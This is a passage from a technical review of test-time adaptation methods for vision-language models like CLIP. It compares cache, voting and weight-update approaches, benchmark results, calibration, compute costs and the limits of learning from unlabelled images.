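DeYO closes a little under a quarter of the accuracy gap between corrupted and ordinary images, but the adapted model still mislabels almost two images in three, so an operator could not rely on it in a storm this severe. Still, the result weakens the argument that broad pretraining makes such updates pointless. Instagram pretraining removed the benefit of recalculating statistics, but CLIP, also broadly pretrained, still gained nearly ten points. Huang and colleagues tested only CLIP, and a newer encoder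 that handles corruption better from the start, such as DINOv3, may gain less from an update.

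## The case for adapting the prediction and leaving the weights alone

Tent, SAR and DeYO update the network's own parameters using test images, which makes mistakes hard to undo. Suppose a car's model updates itself on 500 foggy images and misclassifies 40 of them. All 500 images changed the same scales and shifts, so an engineer who later finds the errors can't remove their effect without also losing what the model learned from the other 460. Huang and colleagues add that later updates may reinforce early errors.

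Some researchers therefore leave the network unchanged and use the incoming images to correct its predictions. They keep vectors or statistics from earlier images in a memory beside the model, or compare several crops of the current image. An operator can delete a bad entry from a memory of stored images, and emptying the memory restores the source model exactly. Both encoders also stay as they were at deployment, so the word "pedestrian" still has the same text prototype after a month of fog.

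Even with frozen weights, a model that uses a memory can label the same image differently next week. Accuracy measured before launch therefore applies only to the model with an empty memory.

### How TDA uses two caches

Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, introduced TDA, which stores a few image vectors per class in two small caches. The positive cache holds examples of what each class looks like in the current stream. The negative cache holds images that left CLIP hesitating. For each new image, TDA does the following:

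1. CLIP's frozen encoders give the image a vector $f$, a predicted class and an entropy.
2. The positive cache has three places per class. If the predicted class has a free place, $f$ goes in, with the prediction as its pseudo-label.
3. If all three places are full, the new image replaces the stored one with the highest entropy, but only if its own entropy is lower.
4. If the entropy lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the image can also enter the negative cache, which has two places per class and the same replacement rule. TDA marks every class to which CLIP gave this image a probability above 0.03.
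5. TDA compares $f$ with all the stored vectors and corrects the text scores.

The corrected score for class $k$ is

$$S_k = \text{text}_k + \sum_{i \in P_k} A(f \cdot q_i) - \sum_{j \in N_k} A(f \cdot q_j), \qquad A(z) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta(1-z)}$$

$P_k$ is the set of positive entries for class $k$, $N_k$ is the set of negative entries marked for that class, and $q$ is a stored vector. The function $A$ gives near-identical images a weight close to $\alpha$ and reduces the weight as similarity falls, faster for larger $\beta$. Karmanov and colleagues' equations contain two minus signs that cancel if taken literally. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) restates the rule with the negative term subtracted, as the method's purpose requires.

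The foggy pedestrian from the first section shows the effect. Its cosines, divided by the temperature, gave text scores of 23 for "pedestrian", 24 for "cyclist" and 20 for "car", so CLIP chose "cyclist". Suppose two people closer to the camera, whom CLIP recognized, are already in the positive cache, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the new image. A stored cyclist has a similarity of 0.6 and a stored car 0.5. The negative cache holds one image, with a similarity of 0.7, that CLIP had rated 0.88 "cyclist", 0.10 "car" and 0.02 "pedestrian", so it carries marks for the first two. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 5$ (all these values are invented), the scores are:

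| Class | Text score | Positive cache | Negative cache | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 23 | +1.95 | 0 | 24.95 | 0.752 |
| Cyclist | 24 | +0.27 | −0.45 | 23.82 | 0.244 |
| Car | 20 | +0.16 | −0.45 | 19.72 | 0.004 |

The answer changes to "pedestrian" because the image looks more like earlier foggy pedestrians than like the earlier cyclist. No prototype has moved.

TDA takes its pseudo-labels from the text prototypes, not the corrected scores. A wrong cache entry can therefore make later predictions wrong, but it can't affect the label of the next stored image. Tent lacks this separation because each update changes the model that produces the next prediction.

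Both caches improve accuracy. On ImageNet, with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, accuracy was 59.81% without a cache, 60.82% with the positive cache alone, 60.83% with the negative cache alone and 61.35% with both. Enlarging the caches did not help. Karmanov and colleagues explain that a larger negative cache admits images with higher entropy, whose labels are noisier.

### Summaries instead of stored images

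With three places per class, TDA discards nearly every image it receives. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *DOTA* that this causes severe forgetting. Their method, DoTA, keeps a running estimate of how each class's image vectors are distributed. Each new image updates the estimate and can then be discarded. To classify an image, DoTA applies Bayes's rule, modelling each class's vectors as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). Unlike a plain average, a distribution records how much a class varies. Suppose that, along one direction of the vector space, pedestrians in the stream average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and cyclists average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. An image at 0.40 is equally far from both averages, but it is two standard deviations from the pedestrian average and only two thirds of one from the cyclist average. If the two classes are equally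 common, "cyclist" is therefore about twice as likely.

OnZeta uses class frequencies, which it estimates from CLIP's predictions along the stream. If pedestrians are four times as common as cyclists on a street, and CLIP's probabilities assume equal frequencies, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds for "pedestrian" by four, which would raise the foggy pedestrian's probability from 0.265 to 0.59. But the frequencies are estimated from the same predictions that need correcting. If fog makes CLIP label half the pedestrians as cyclists, cyclists will seem more common than they are, and a correction based on that count would add to the error.

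ECALP connects images to one another. It builds a graph in which similar images have strong links, and passes labels along the links from the class descriptions. Take a near pedestrian whose links are 0.6 to the text "pedestrian" and 0.4 to a distant pedestrian. The distant one has a link of 0.7 to the near one and 0.3 to the text "cyclist". Let $a$ and $b$ be the strength of the label "pedestrian" for the near and distant person. If each image takes the weighted average of its neighbours, then

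$$a = 0.6 + 0.4\,b, \qquad b = 0.7\,a,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.83$ and $b \approx 0.58$. The distant person comes out as a pedestrian although the only text directly linked to that image is "cyclist". This depends on the links joining images of the same class. If fog makes all distant figures look alike, labels will leak between classes.

The simplest memory is that of PTA, from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. It keeps one vector $P_k$ per class and lets every image contribute to every class, in proportion to CLIP's confidence. If CLIP gives class $k$ the probability $s_k$, the update is

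$$P_k \leftarrow (1-\beta_k)\,P_k + \beta_k f, \qquad \beta_k = 1 - e^{-s_k/h}$$

The constant $h$ sets how quickly the vectors change. With $h = 10$, an invented value, the foggy pedestrian moves the "cyclist" vector 7.0% of the way towards itself and the "pedestrian" vector 2.6%. TDA would have stored it under "cyclist" or not stored it at all. PTA then mixes each class vector with the text prototype to keep the image-based vectors from drifting out of the space that images and text share. It adds the resulting probabilities to CLIP's own.

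These summaries weaken one argument for a memory. An operator can delete a wrong image from TDA's cache, but can't remove one that DoTA or PTA has already blended into an average. The operator can still reset the whole class.

### Several views of one image

A system can also gather evidence from the current image alone and keep nothing afterwards. TPT does this by tuning a prompt on the confident ones among 64 views of the image. Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that the tuning adds little, because the average prediction $\bar p$ over the views already contains the better answer.

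They argue first that tuning with TPT's loss should leave the winning class in $\bar p$ unchanged, because lowering entropy tends to favour the class already ahead, as with Tent on a single image. Second, they argue that $\bar p$ should make fewer errors than a prediction from one view, just as a majority vote can be more accurate than a single voter. If seven voters choose between two answers, and each is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only 12.6% of the time. TPT makes its final prediction by classifying the original image again with the tuned prompt. If both steps hold, that prediction can't beat the average that was available before tuning.

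Farina and colleagues prove the first step under a very weak condition. Rearranged, it requires only that the leading class keep some probability after the update, which a softmax guarantees. The proof must therefore rely on the entropy reaching its minimum, whereas TPT makes only one small update. Stronger evidence comes from their experiments on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, where tuning left the leading class in $\bar p$ largely unchanged. The second step is also only approximate, since 64 crops of one photograph are not independent.

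One problem remains with simply reading off $\bar p$. Farina and colleagues found that cropping makes CLIP overconfident, so a few views with extreme probabilities can dominate the average. Their method, ZERO, counts votes instead:

1. Make 64 views by random cropping and flipping.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest entropy, which is six views.
3. Give each of these one vote for its top class.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

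Suppose the model predicts "pedestrian" with probability 0.60 on four of the six views and "cyclist" with probability 0.99 on the other two. If these are the only two classes, averaging the probabilities gives "cyclist" 0.597, while voting gives "pedestrian" a four-to-two majority. The method's name refers to the softmax temperature, which turns each prediction into a single vote when set to zero.

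MTA (Zanella and Ayed, 2024, *On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models*) combines the views' vectors before classifying anything. It uses a procedure called mean shift to find the point where the vectors lie most densely. Mean shift starts from a point, moves to a weighted average of the vectors around it, with nearby ones counting most, and repeats until it stops moving. If four views had the values 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.70 along some direction, the ordinary mean would be 0.41 and the dense point about 0.31. MTA also learns a score for how well each view fits with the rest, which replaces ZERO's fixed entropy cut-off. MTA then uses the text prototypes to classify the resulting vector.

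Cropping helps when part of the picture is misleading, such as a busy background, but fog and sensor noise affect every crop. On Huang and colleagues' corrupted images, ZERO scored slightly below unadapted CLIP. Farina and colleagues also report that all the methods they tested failed consistently on satellite images, which are very different from CLIP's training data.

### Time and memory

A gradient step requires a backward pass through the network and memory to store intermediate results. Methods that leave the weights alone need neither. Huang and colleagues measured about 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per image for most of them, compared with 0.21 for TPS, 0.35 for TPT and 0.57 for BATCLIP. DiffTPT, a version of TPT that generates extra views with a diffusion model, took 21 seconds. A camera that records ten images a second leaves 0.10 seconds for each, so even the faster methods would only just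 keep up on that hardware.

| Method | What changes | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | Nothing | 0.75 |
| TPS | Text prototypes, by gradient | 0.94 |
| OnZeta | Statistics from the stream | 1.31 |
| TDA | Two caches | 1.34 |
| MTA | Nothing | 1.65 |
| ZERO | Nothing | 1.78 |
| DoTA | Class distributions | 1.99 |
| TPT | Prompt, by gradient | 3.80 |
| BATCLIP | Normalization layers, by gradient | 8.54 |

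TPS uses less memory than any of the gradient-free methods here. Huang and colleagues' text gives it 1.30 GiB instead of 0.94, but even the higher figure is marginally the lowest. Its gradients don't pass through an encoder, so memory use is a good argument against TPT and BATCLIP but not against every gradient update.

For 1,000 classes, TDA's caches hold at most 5,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 10 megabytes, so most of its extra 0.59 GiB must be working memory.

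TPT's memory use and running time also depend on the number of classes, because each update runs the text encoder on every class name. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Farina and colleagues found that TPT used 17.66 GB of memory and took 0.57 seconds per image, while ZERO used 1.40 GB and took 0.06 seconds. ZERO still runs the image encoder on all 64 views.

Published timings for the same method can differ a lot. Karmanov and colleagues processed ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in 12 minutes with plain CLIP, 16 minutes with TDA and almost 13 hours with TPT. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1 hour 34 minutes for TDA, because every adaptation method in its comparison had to prepare the same augmented views as TPT. An operator who wants TDA for its speed would do better to leave those views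 out.

Without them, searching the cache takes up a noticeable part of the running time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues timed TDA at 44.56 images a second on ImageNet, about half the speed of plain CLIP, while PTA reached 81.83.

### Wrong and outdated entries

The main objection to a memory is that it learns from the same pseudo-labels as a weight update. In the worked example, suppose CLIP had mistaken the most similar stored person for a cyclist. That entry would add 1.21 to "cyclist" instead of "pedestrian", and the probability of "pedestrian" would be 0.21, compared with 0.265 without a memory. The memory would have made CLIP more confident in a wrong answer.

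TDA's replacement rule is meant to improve the cache over time by replacing entries with lower-entropy ones. But Liang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the stored labels declined as the stream went on in the existing cache methods they tested. They attribute this to entropy, which becomes unreliable under a shift because CLIP can be confident and wrong. Under TDA's rule, a confident mistake stays in the cache until an image with an even more confident prediction replaces it. *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), from another group, addresses the same problem, judging by its title.

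Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that cache methods overtook plain CLIP on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, only after more than 1,000 images. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the cache methods' accuracy fell as more images arrived. These findings come from teams proposing rival methods, but they agree with each other and follow from how the caches work.

Liang and colleagues' remedy, part of a method called ReTA, is to ask for a second opinion before trusting a low entropy. They build three slightly different text vectors for each class and let each one classify the image. If $n$ of the three agree on the most common answer, ReTA multiplies the entropy by

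$$w = 1 + \log\!\left(R \cdot \frac{3}{n}\right),$$

where $R$ is 1 if that answer matches the original prediction and larger if it doesn't. An image on which only two agree has its entropy multiplied by at least 1.41, so it loses its place sooner. This step alone raised average accuracy from 66.04% to 66.53% on ImageNet and its shifted versions, and from 69.79% to 70.41% on ten other datasets. The gain is modest, perhaps because the three text vectors are so alike that they often make the same mistake. ReTA gets more from its other component, which adjusts the text vectors by gradient and so gives up the fixed prototypes that made a memory attractive.

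Entries can also be correct but out of date, and TDA doesn't remove them because of their age. In the fog example, a clear image of a pedestrian had an entropy of 0.09 and a foggy one 0.645. Once three clear images fill the places for "pedestrian", the foggy one can't get in, so the cache holds only clear images just when the system needs examples of fog. When the fog lifts, clear images quickly replace the foggy ones. Outdated entries do less harm than wrong ones, since a clear image is less similar to a foggy one and gets less weight, but they take up places that useful entries could fill.

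PTA does forget old content, which keeps a share of $e^{-C/h}$, where $C$ is the total confidence that later images have given the class. With $h = 10$, about seven images assigned to the class with full confidence halve the weight of everything before them. A small $h$ lets the average adapt quickly when the weather changes, but each class then depends on a handful of recent images, which in video may all show the same person. A larger $h$ makes the average steadier but slower to adapt to fog. A plain average over the whole stream is slower still, since 100 foggy images after 10,000 clear ones make up only about 1% of it.

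Memories are also sensitive to which classes appear. On a motorway, the places for "car" can fill within seconds while those for "pedestrian" stay empty for an hour. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) tested adaptation methods on batches with only some of the classes and on poorly mixed streams. They found that current methods, including ones that leave the weights alone, systematically damaged CLIP's original robustness under these conditions.

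## How much adaptation gains when methods are compared on equal terms

Papers that propose an adaptation method usually copy rival methods' scores from earlier papers. Sheng and colleagues warn that a lead of a point or two may then reflect only a different prompt or checkpoint. Two benchmarks reran many methods in shared code to remove such differences. TTA-VLM, by Sheng and colleagues, covers eight episodic and seven online methods on CLIP, and the episodic ones on SigLIP as well. TTABC, by Huang and colleagues, covers more than 20 methods on CLIP and includes corrupted images, which TTA-VLM leaves out.

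### Small gains over a method from 2022

TTA-VLM tests every method with the same pretrained weights and prompt, and with the settings that method's designers recommend. All episodic methods receive the same 64 views of each image. One view is lightly altered, and the other 63 come from AugMix, a procedure that blends several random distortions of a picture. Online methods receive the images one at a time in a fixed order, and some also use the 64 views.

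The 15 datasets are ImageNet, its four shifted versions (ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch) and ten collections that researchers call fine-grained. Most of these ten involve telling similar things apart, such as cat breeds or aircraft variants, but they also include textures, indoor scenes and satellite images (EuroSAT). Gains on these ten are only indirect evidence about appearance shift. Aircraft photographs, for example, are hard for CLIP to classify mainly because of the class names.

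The table gives results for the mid-sized CLIP model. DMN is a memory method that stores the vectors of earlier test images. Sheng and colleagues ran it both with a single view of each image and with all 64.

| Method | Average of four shifted sets (%) | Average of ten fine-grained sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.20 | 63.71 |
| TPT | 60.80 | 64.85 |
| TPS | 61.77 | 64.64 |
| MTA | 61.53 | 64.86 |
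| ZERO | 62.48 | 63.92 |
| TDA | 58.62 | 66.29 |
| ECALP | 58.86 | 67.95 |
| DMN, one view | 57.78 | 66.18 |
| DMN, 64 views | 62.52 | 66.76 |

On the shifted sets, TPT, which appeared in 2022, gained 3.6 points over unadapted CLIP, and the best later method added only 1.7 more. On the fine-grained sets, no later episodic method improved on TPT by more than a hundredth of a point, while the memory methods in the table gained between 2.5 and 4.2 points over unadapted CLIP. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, TPT was the best episodic method on these sets, at 57.80% compared with 55.84% unadapted. (The paper's text gives TPT 55.7%, which contradicts its own table and would put TPT below the unadapted model.)

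DMN's two rows separate the effect of remembering earlier images from the effect of using many views of the same image. On shifted images, the memory alone gained 0.6 points, and the extra views added another 4.7.

A few datasets also produce much of the average gains. ZERO gained 12.0 points on ImageNet-A but 3.1 on average across the other three shifted sets. Many photographs in ImageNet-A have unusual backgrounds, which a crop can remove. EuroSAT alone accounted for 43% of TDA's total gain on the ten fine-grained sets.

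SigLIP averaged 67.34% on the four shifted sets without adaptation, and between 62.92% and 72.44% with it, depending on the method. RLCF, which updates the model towards answers that score well under a separate CLIP model, had the lowest average. CLIP is the weaker of the two models here, so it is probably a poor guide. ZERO had the highest average, and again most of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose by 16.8 points. On the other three sets ZERO gained 1.2 points on average, with a slight loss on sketches.

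On the fine-grained sets, only TPT beat unadapted SigLIP, with 74.12% accuracy against 73.89%. ZERO fell to 71.41%, mostly because its accuracy on EuroSAT dropped from 41.33% to 24.48%.

On both averages, unadapted SigLIP also beat every adapted version of the CLIP model with the same size of image encoder. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised each average by about 10 points, at least 1.9 times the gain from the best adaptation of CLIP.

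### Costs that accuracy does not show

A car might slow down whenever its vision model is unsure. This works only if the model's probabilities match how often it is right, a property called calibration. Sheng and colleagues measured it by sorting predictions into 20 bins by confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{20} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

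Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ images, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. If the model averages 90% confidence in a bin and gets 70% of those images right, the gap for that bin is 20 points. The results are for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. C-TPT adds a penalty to TPT based on how far the text prototypes spread out.

| Method | Accuracy, fine-grained (%) | Calibration error, fine-grained | Calibration error, ImageNet and shifted versions |
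|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.84 | 5.70 | 6.07 |
| C-TPT | 57.37 | 6.61 | 12.01 |
| TPT | 57.80 | 11.30 | 16.44 |
| TDA | 58.10 | 9.21 | 11.53 |
| TPS | 56.86 | 21.16 | 36.50 |
| ECALP | 59.38 | 32.21 | 52.95 |

Every method worsened calibration, and ECALP, the most accurate method in the table, worsened it most. On ImageNet-A, ECALP labels 22.29% of images correctly and has a calibration error of 75.79. Sheng and colleagues attribute the general pattern to overconfidence. If overconfidence accounts for nearly all of ECALP's error on ImageNet-A, its average confidence is about 98%, and a rule that slows the car at low confidence would almost never trigger. Rescaling the probabilities could correct uniform overconfidence, but engineers normally need labelled images to choose the scale.

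Adaptation also made it slightly harder to spot objects that belong to none of the model's classes. Sheng and colleagues hid half the class names in each fine-grained dataset and measured how well the model's confidence separated images of the remaining classes from images of the hidden ones. Their score is the chance that a random image of a known class gets higher confidence than a random image of a hidden class, so guessing scores 50%. Unadapted CLIP scored 66.20%, and the seven episodic methods scored between 62.08% and 65.57%.

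Unfamiliar images can make online methods less accurate on the other images in the stream. When images of hidden classes were mixed in, TDA and ECALP lost about 0.3 points on the known classes, OnZeta lost 1.2, and DPE, which adjusts text and image vectors for each class together, lost 2.1. Images that an attacker had altered to fool CLIP did more harm, cutting TDA's accuracy on the unaltered EuroSAT images from 33.28% to 23.12%, almost exactly the level of CLIP without a memory. Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods stored the altered images, which made their class vectors inaccurate.

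Voting over views, however, gave some protection. On ImageNet images altered in this way, unadapted CLIP got none right, while ZERO, which uses this voting, got 38.93% right. But the attack targeted plain CLIP, and an attacker who knew about the voting could probably do better.

### Better views matter more than longer optimization

Huang and colleagues changed one setting of TPT and TPS at a time to find out which component produces the gain. They used ImageNet-A, where unadapted CLIP scores 47.87%.

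| Setting | TPT (%) | TPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 64 AugMix views, most confident tenth kept, one step | 52.03 | 58.47 |
| Worst and best of six learning rates | 47.44 and 52.71 | 51.96 and 59.05 |
| 20 steps instead of one | 56.11 | 59.21 |
| All views kept | 49.07 | 50.75 |
| Plain crops and flips instead of AugMix | 53.77 | 62.00 |

Twenty gradient steps per image raised TPT's accuracy by 4.1 points but made it 15 times slower, increasing the time for 7,500 images from 26 minutes to almost seven hours. TPS gained only 0.7 points from the extra steps. Using more views with a single step raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS.

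The filter matters even more than this for TPS, which loses 7.7 points if it keeps every view. The filter depends on low-entropy predictions being correct more often, as they were in Huang and colleagues' data. Replacing AugMix with ordinary crops gained TPS another 3.5 points, nearly five times the gain from 19 extra steps. That advantage depends on the dataset, since the two kinds of view gave TPS the same accuracy on ImageNet-R to within 0.01 points.

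Huang and colleagues conclude that the images supplied to the update matter more than the amount of optimization. The results for DMN in TTA-VLM fit this conclusion, since most of DMN's gain on shifted images came from the extra views, without any gradient step.

At a learning rate of 0.05, TPS reached its best accuracy, while TPT fell below the unadapted model. Entropy would go down in both cases, so an operator without labels would have no direct way to tell which method had improved accuracy.

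### Different shifts favour different methods

TTABC's main comparison covers the four natural shifts of ImageNet, ten fine-grained datasets and ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The table gives each method's gain over unadapted CLIP, which scores 57.20%, 63.76% and 25.51% on the three groups.

| Method | What it adapts | Natural shifts (points) | Fine-grained sets (points) | Corruptions (points) |
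|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | Prompt | +2.71 | +1.23 | +0.04 |
| TPS | Text prototypes | +5.81 | +1.41 | +1.92 |
| ZERO | Nothing; votes over views | +3.73 | +0.35 | −2.56 |
| DoTA | Memory | +5.33 | +2.14 | +0.30 |
| TDA | Memory | +1.30 | +2.73 | +2.35 |
| ECALP | Memory | +3.01 | +4.27 | +4.25 |
| OnZeta | Memory | +2.66 | +5.63 | +3.87 |
| SAR | Normalization layers | +0.27 | +0.17 | +6.11 |
| DeYO | Normalization layers | +0.66 | +0.57 | +9.47 |

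TPS leads on natural shifts with 63.01%, OnZeta on the fine-grained sets with 69.39%, and DeYO on corruptions with 34.98%. (Huang and colleagues' text gives TPS 64.46% on natural shifts because it counts ordinary ImageNet as a fifth set.)

Their explanation is based on what each shift leaves intact. A painting of a dog still belongs near the text prototype for "dog", so a small correction to the prototype or a vote over several views is enough. The name of an aircraft variant may give CLIP very little information. Several crops of one photograph can't add what is missing, but a stream of such photographs can, because it shows what the members of each class have in common. Corruption disturbs the image statistics that normalization layers correct.

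But two of the three winners had an advantage in TTABC. TPS used the GPT-4 descriptions mentioned earlier, and OnZeta used seven prompt templates where most methods used one. Huang and colleagues also averaged OnZeta's predictions over five random orders of the stream, which is impossible for a camera that sees each image once. In TTA-VLM, with one prompt and one order, TPS's lead over TPT on natural shifts shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.0, and ZERO overtakes TPS. OnZeta's gain on the fine-grained sets shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.0, less than the gains of TDA and ECALP. In both benchmarks, several views help most on natural shifts and a memory helps most on fine-grained classes, but the best method for each differs. Only TTABC tested corruptions.

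Extra prompts are fair in themselves, since an operator can write them without adding work during use, but a comparison needs to give the same text to every method, including the unadapted model. In TTA-VLM's test on the texture dataset, using several templates raised the accuracy of unadapted CLIP by 0.94 points and that of ZERO by 3.1, while some online methods lost accuracy.

Averages over corruptions can also hide large losses. TPT's average accuracy barely changes, but its accuracy falls from 13.25% to 8.86% under Gaussian noise and rises from 17.09% to 19.40% under low contrast. ZERO's accuracy falls to 3.78% under Gaussian noise. This is likely because both methods select the crops with the most confident predictions, and in extremely noisy images those predictions are often wrong. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, summarizes an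 October 2025 talk by Bartlomiej Twardowski with a similar preliminary finding, that better prompting could not make up for the accuracy that vision-language models lose under corruption.

Two methods failed almost completely on corrupted images. R-TPT, a version of TPT that lowers the entropy of each selected view separately, averaged 4.54% accuracy. BCA, which re-estimates class vectors and class frequencies from the model's own predictions, averaged 3.93%. Under Gaussian noise, BCA scored 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. BCA's errors can build up over the image stream, but accumulated errors can't explain R-TPT's result because it resets for each image. Both methods scored slightly above unadapted CLIP on natural shifts, so validating only on those datasets would not have revealed these failures.

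### Conditions in which adaptation hurts or does nothing

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, looked at individual conditions instead of averages. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions at five severities to small images in ten classes, and started each of the 75 conditions with a fresh copy of the model and 10,000 images. The model was a WideResNet, an ordinary convolutional network with batch normalization. They did not test a large foundation model, so the size of their gains is weak evidence of how much CLIP or DINOv3 would gain.

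The three methods were recalculated normalization statistics, Tent and a reimplementation of EATA. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the statistics alone and 12.3 for EATA. The gain was much larger where the unadapted model was less accurate. Averaged over the corruptions, Tent raised accuracy from 86.90% to 90.87% at the lowest severity and from 56.49% to 81.42% at the highest. Under the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, it raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%. The average gain was 28.0 points for noise but only 5.1 for weather effects, where the unadapted model was already fairly accurate.

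Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, and the other two methods did so in seven. All of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. Tent's largest loss was 1.14 points, under the mildest change in brightness.

Whether such losses matter depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose that Tent costs 1.14 points in easy conditions and gains 5.10 in bad weather, its average for weather effects. It then raises overall accuracy only if bad weather supplies more than

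$$\frac{1.14}{1.14 + 5.10} \approx 18\%$$

of the images. A car in a dry climate may never reach that share, although its operator might still accept a small loss on clear days for fewer mistakes in a storm.

EATA did almost nothing beyond recalculating the statistics, and its accuracy differed from that of recalculation alone by an average of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its filtering of unreliable images. Judging by their settings, the cause is probably EATA's other filter, which skips images whose predictions are too close to a running average, with the limit set at a cosine of 0.05. With ten equally common classes, the running average is about 0.1 for every class, and a fully confident prediction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with it, so the filter skips nearly every image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same cosine is $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$,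 and confident predictions pass. A limit that works for 1,000 classes can disable the method for ten, and an operator who looked only at the gain over the unadapted model would not notice.

### Choosing a default when the shift is unknown

An operator who expects sensor noise can choose a normalization update, and one with unusual classes can choose a memory. Many operators don't know what to expect and have no labelled images from the new conditions to test settings on. Huang and colleagues call choosing the kind of method during use an open challenge, and Sheng and colleagues say the same of tuning its settings. Published defaults don't always avoid the problem. For A-TPT, another variant of TPT, TTABC follows the original paper and sets a penalty's strength to 10 on natural shifts and 80 on fine-grained datasets, so the operator would have to know the shift to use the recommended value.

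One cautious rule is to fix all settings in advance and pick the method whose smallest gain across kinds of shift is largest. Among the methods in TTABC, that is ECALP, which gains at least 3.0 points on each of the three groups, compared with at least 2.7 for OnZeta, 1.4 for TPS and 0.6 for DeYO. But ECALP gained only 1.7 points on natural shifts in TTA-VLM and lost slightly on ImageNet-A. Its poor calibration would also rule it out for any system that acts on the model's confidence.

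The benchmarks also give good reason to choose a better encoder before trying to adapt one. Unadapted SigLIP beats all the adapted CLIP models of its size, and unadapted CLIP has the lowest calibration error in TTA-VLM. A fair comparison therefore starts from the best encoder that fits on the device, with good prompts, and counts only the gain from adaptation. The case for leaving the model unchanged is weakest under heavy corruption.

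Adapting once before deployment can beat some methods that adapt during use on corrupted images. CoOp, which learns a text prompt from a few labelled images per class, scored 28.66% on ImageNet-C in TTABC, more than TPT, TPS or TDA, and it adds no work during use. When CoOp was trained on ImageNet, its gains barely carried over to other tasks. It scored 56.20% on TTA-VLM's fine-grained sets, compared with 55.84% for plain CLIP. The benefits of adapting before and during use also don't simply add up. Four episodic methods lowered accuracy when applied on top of MaPLe, a related method that learns prompts for both encoders, and ECALP reached 67.79% with MaPLe, no better than its 67.95% on plain CLIP.

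Engineers can also add artificial noise and fog to labelled images from before launch and run each candidate method on them. This test would expose a method whose accuracy falls to 4%, though it won't predict a method's accuracy in a real storm.

In TTABC, DeYO, which updates the weights, gained 9.5 points under heavy corruption and lost nothing on average on the other two groups. Updating the weights therefore seems to protect against a failing sensor without lowering average accuracy elsewhere. The losses on CIFAR-10-C and the sensitivity to learning rates are reasons to doubt that this holds for every model and setting. A memory gives smaller gains under corruption but larger ones elsewhere, and the operator can empty it if accuracy drops.

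An operator can settle the question for a particular deployment with very few labels by running the unadapted model alongside the adapted one. Images on which both give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy, so only disagreements need labels. Suppose the two models disagree on 600 of 10,000 images, and staff label a random 100 of those. If the adapted model is right on 55, the unadapted model on 30 and neither on 15, the estimated gain is

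$$\frac{600}{10{,}000} \times \frac{55 - 30}{100} = 1.5 \text{ points},$$

with a 95% margin of error of about 1.0 point if the images are independent. Labelling 100 images chosen from the whole stream would give a much less precise answer, because about 94 of them would be images on which the models agree.

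## Whether unlabelled images can show what is correct

An operator can find out which of two models is better by labelling 100 images on which they disagree. But an adaptation method normally has to infer from the images alone which of its predictions are right. For some changes this is impossible, however many images it has.

### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose a city's traffic cameras record many people on electric scooters. Under the operator's rules, a scooter rider is a pedestrian in world A and a cyclist in world B. Nothing else differs, so the cameras record the same images with the same probabilities in both worlds.

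A test looks at any number of unlabelled images and guesses which world they come from. Let $q$ be the probability that it guesses B. The guess depends only on the images, and these have the same distribution in both worlds, so $q$ has the same value in both. The test is wrong with probability $q$ in world A and $1-q$ in world B. If the two worlds are equally likely, its overall chance of error is

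$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Lamaakal and colleagues prove that unlabelled images can't show which of any two labelling rules is correct if both rules share one distribution of images. The argument holds for any sample size, so more unlabelled images don't help.

The same limit applies to adaptation. A method that receives the same images in both worlds will, on average, label the same share $r$ of scooter riders as cyclists. It labels a share $r$ of them correctly in world B and $1-r$ in world A, which averages to half. If scooter riders appear in 10% of the images, every method loses an average of 5 points of accuracy across the two worlds.

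### Why a fixed meaning is not enough

An appearance shift excludes the scooter problem by definition, but the training labels cover only the kinds of image in the training set. Suppose a new sensor shows road users as either bright or dark shapes, unlike anything in training. The bright shapes could be pedestrians and the dark ones cyclists, or the other way round. Neither possibility changes any image's label, because images like these never occurred before. The labelled training images and the unlabelled new ones would be identical in both cases, so the images again can't show which labelling is correct.

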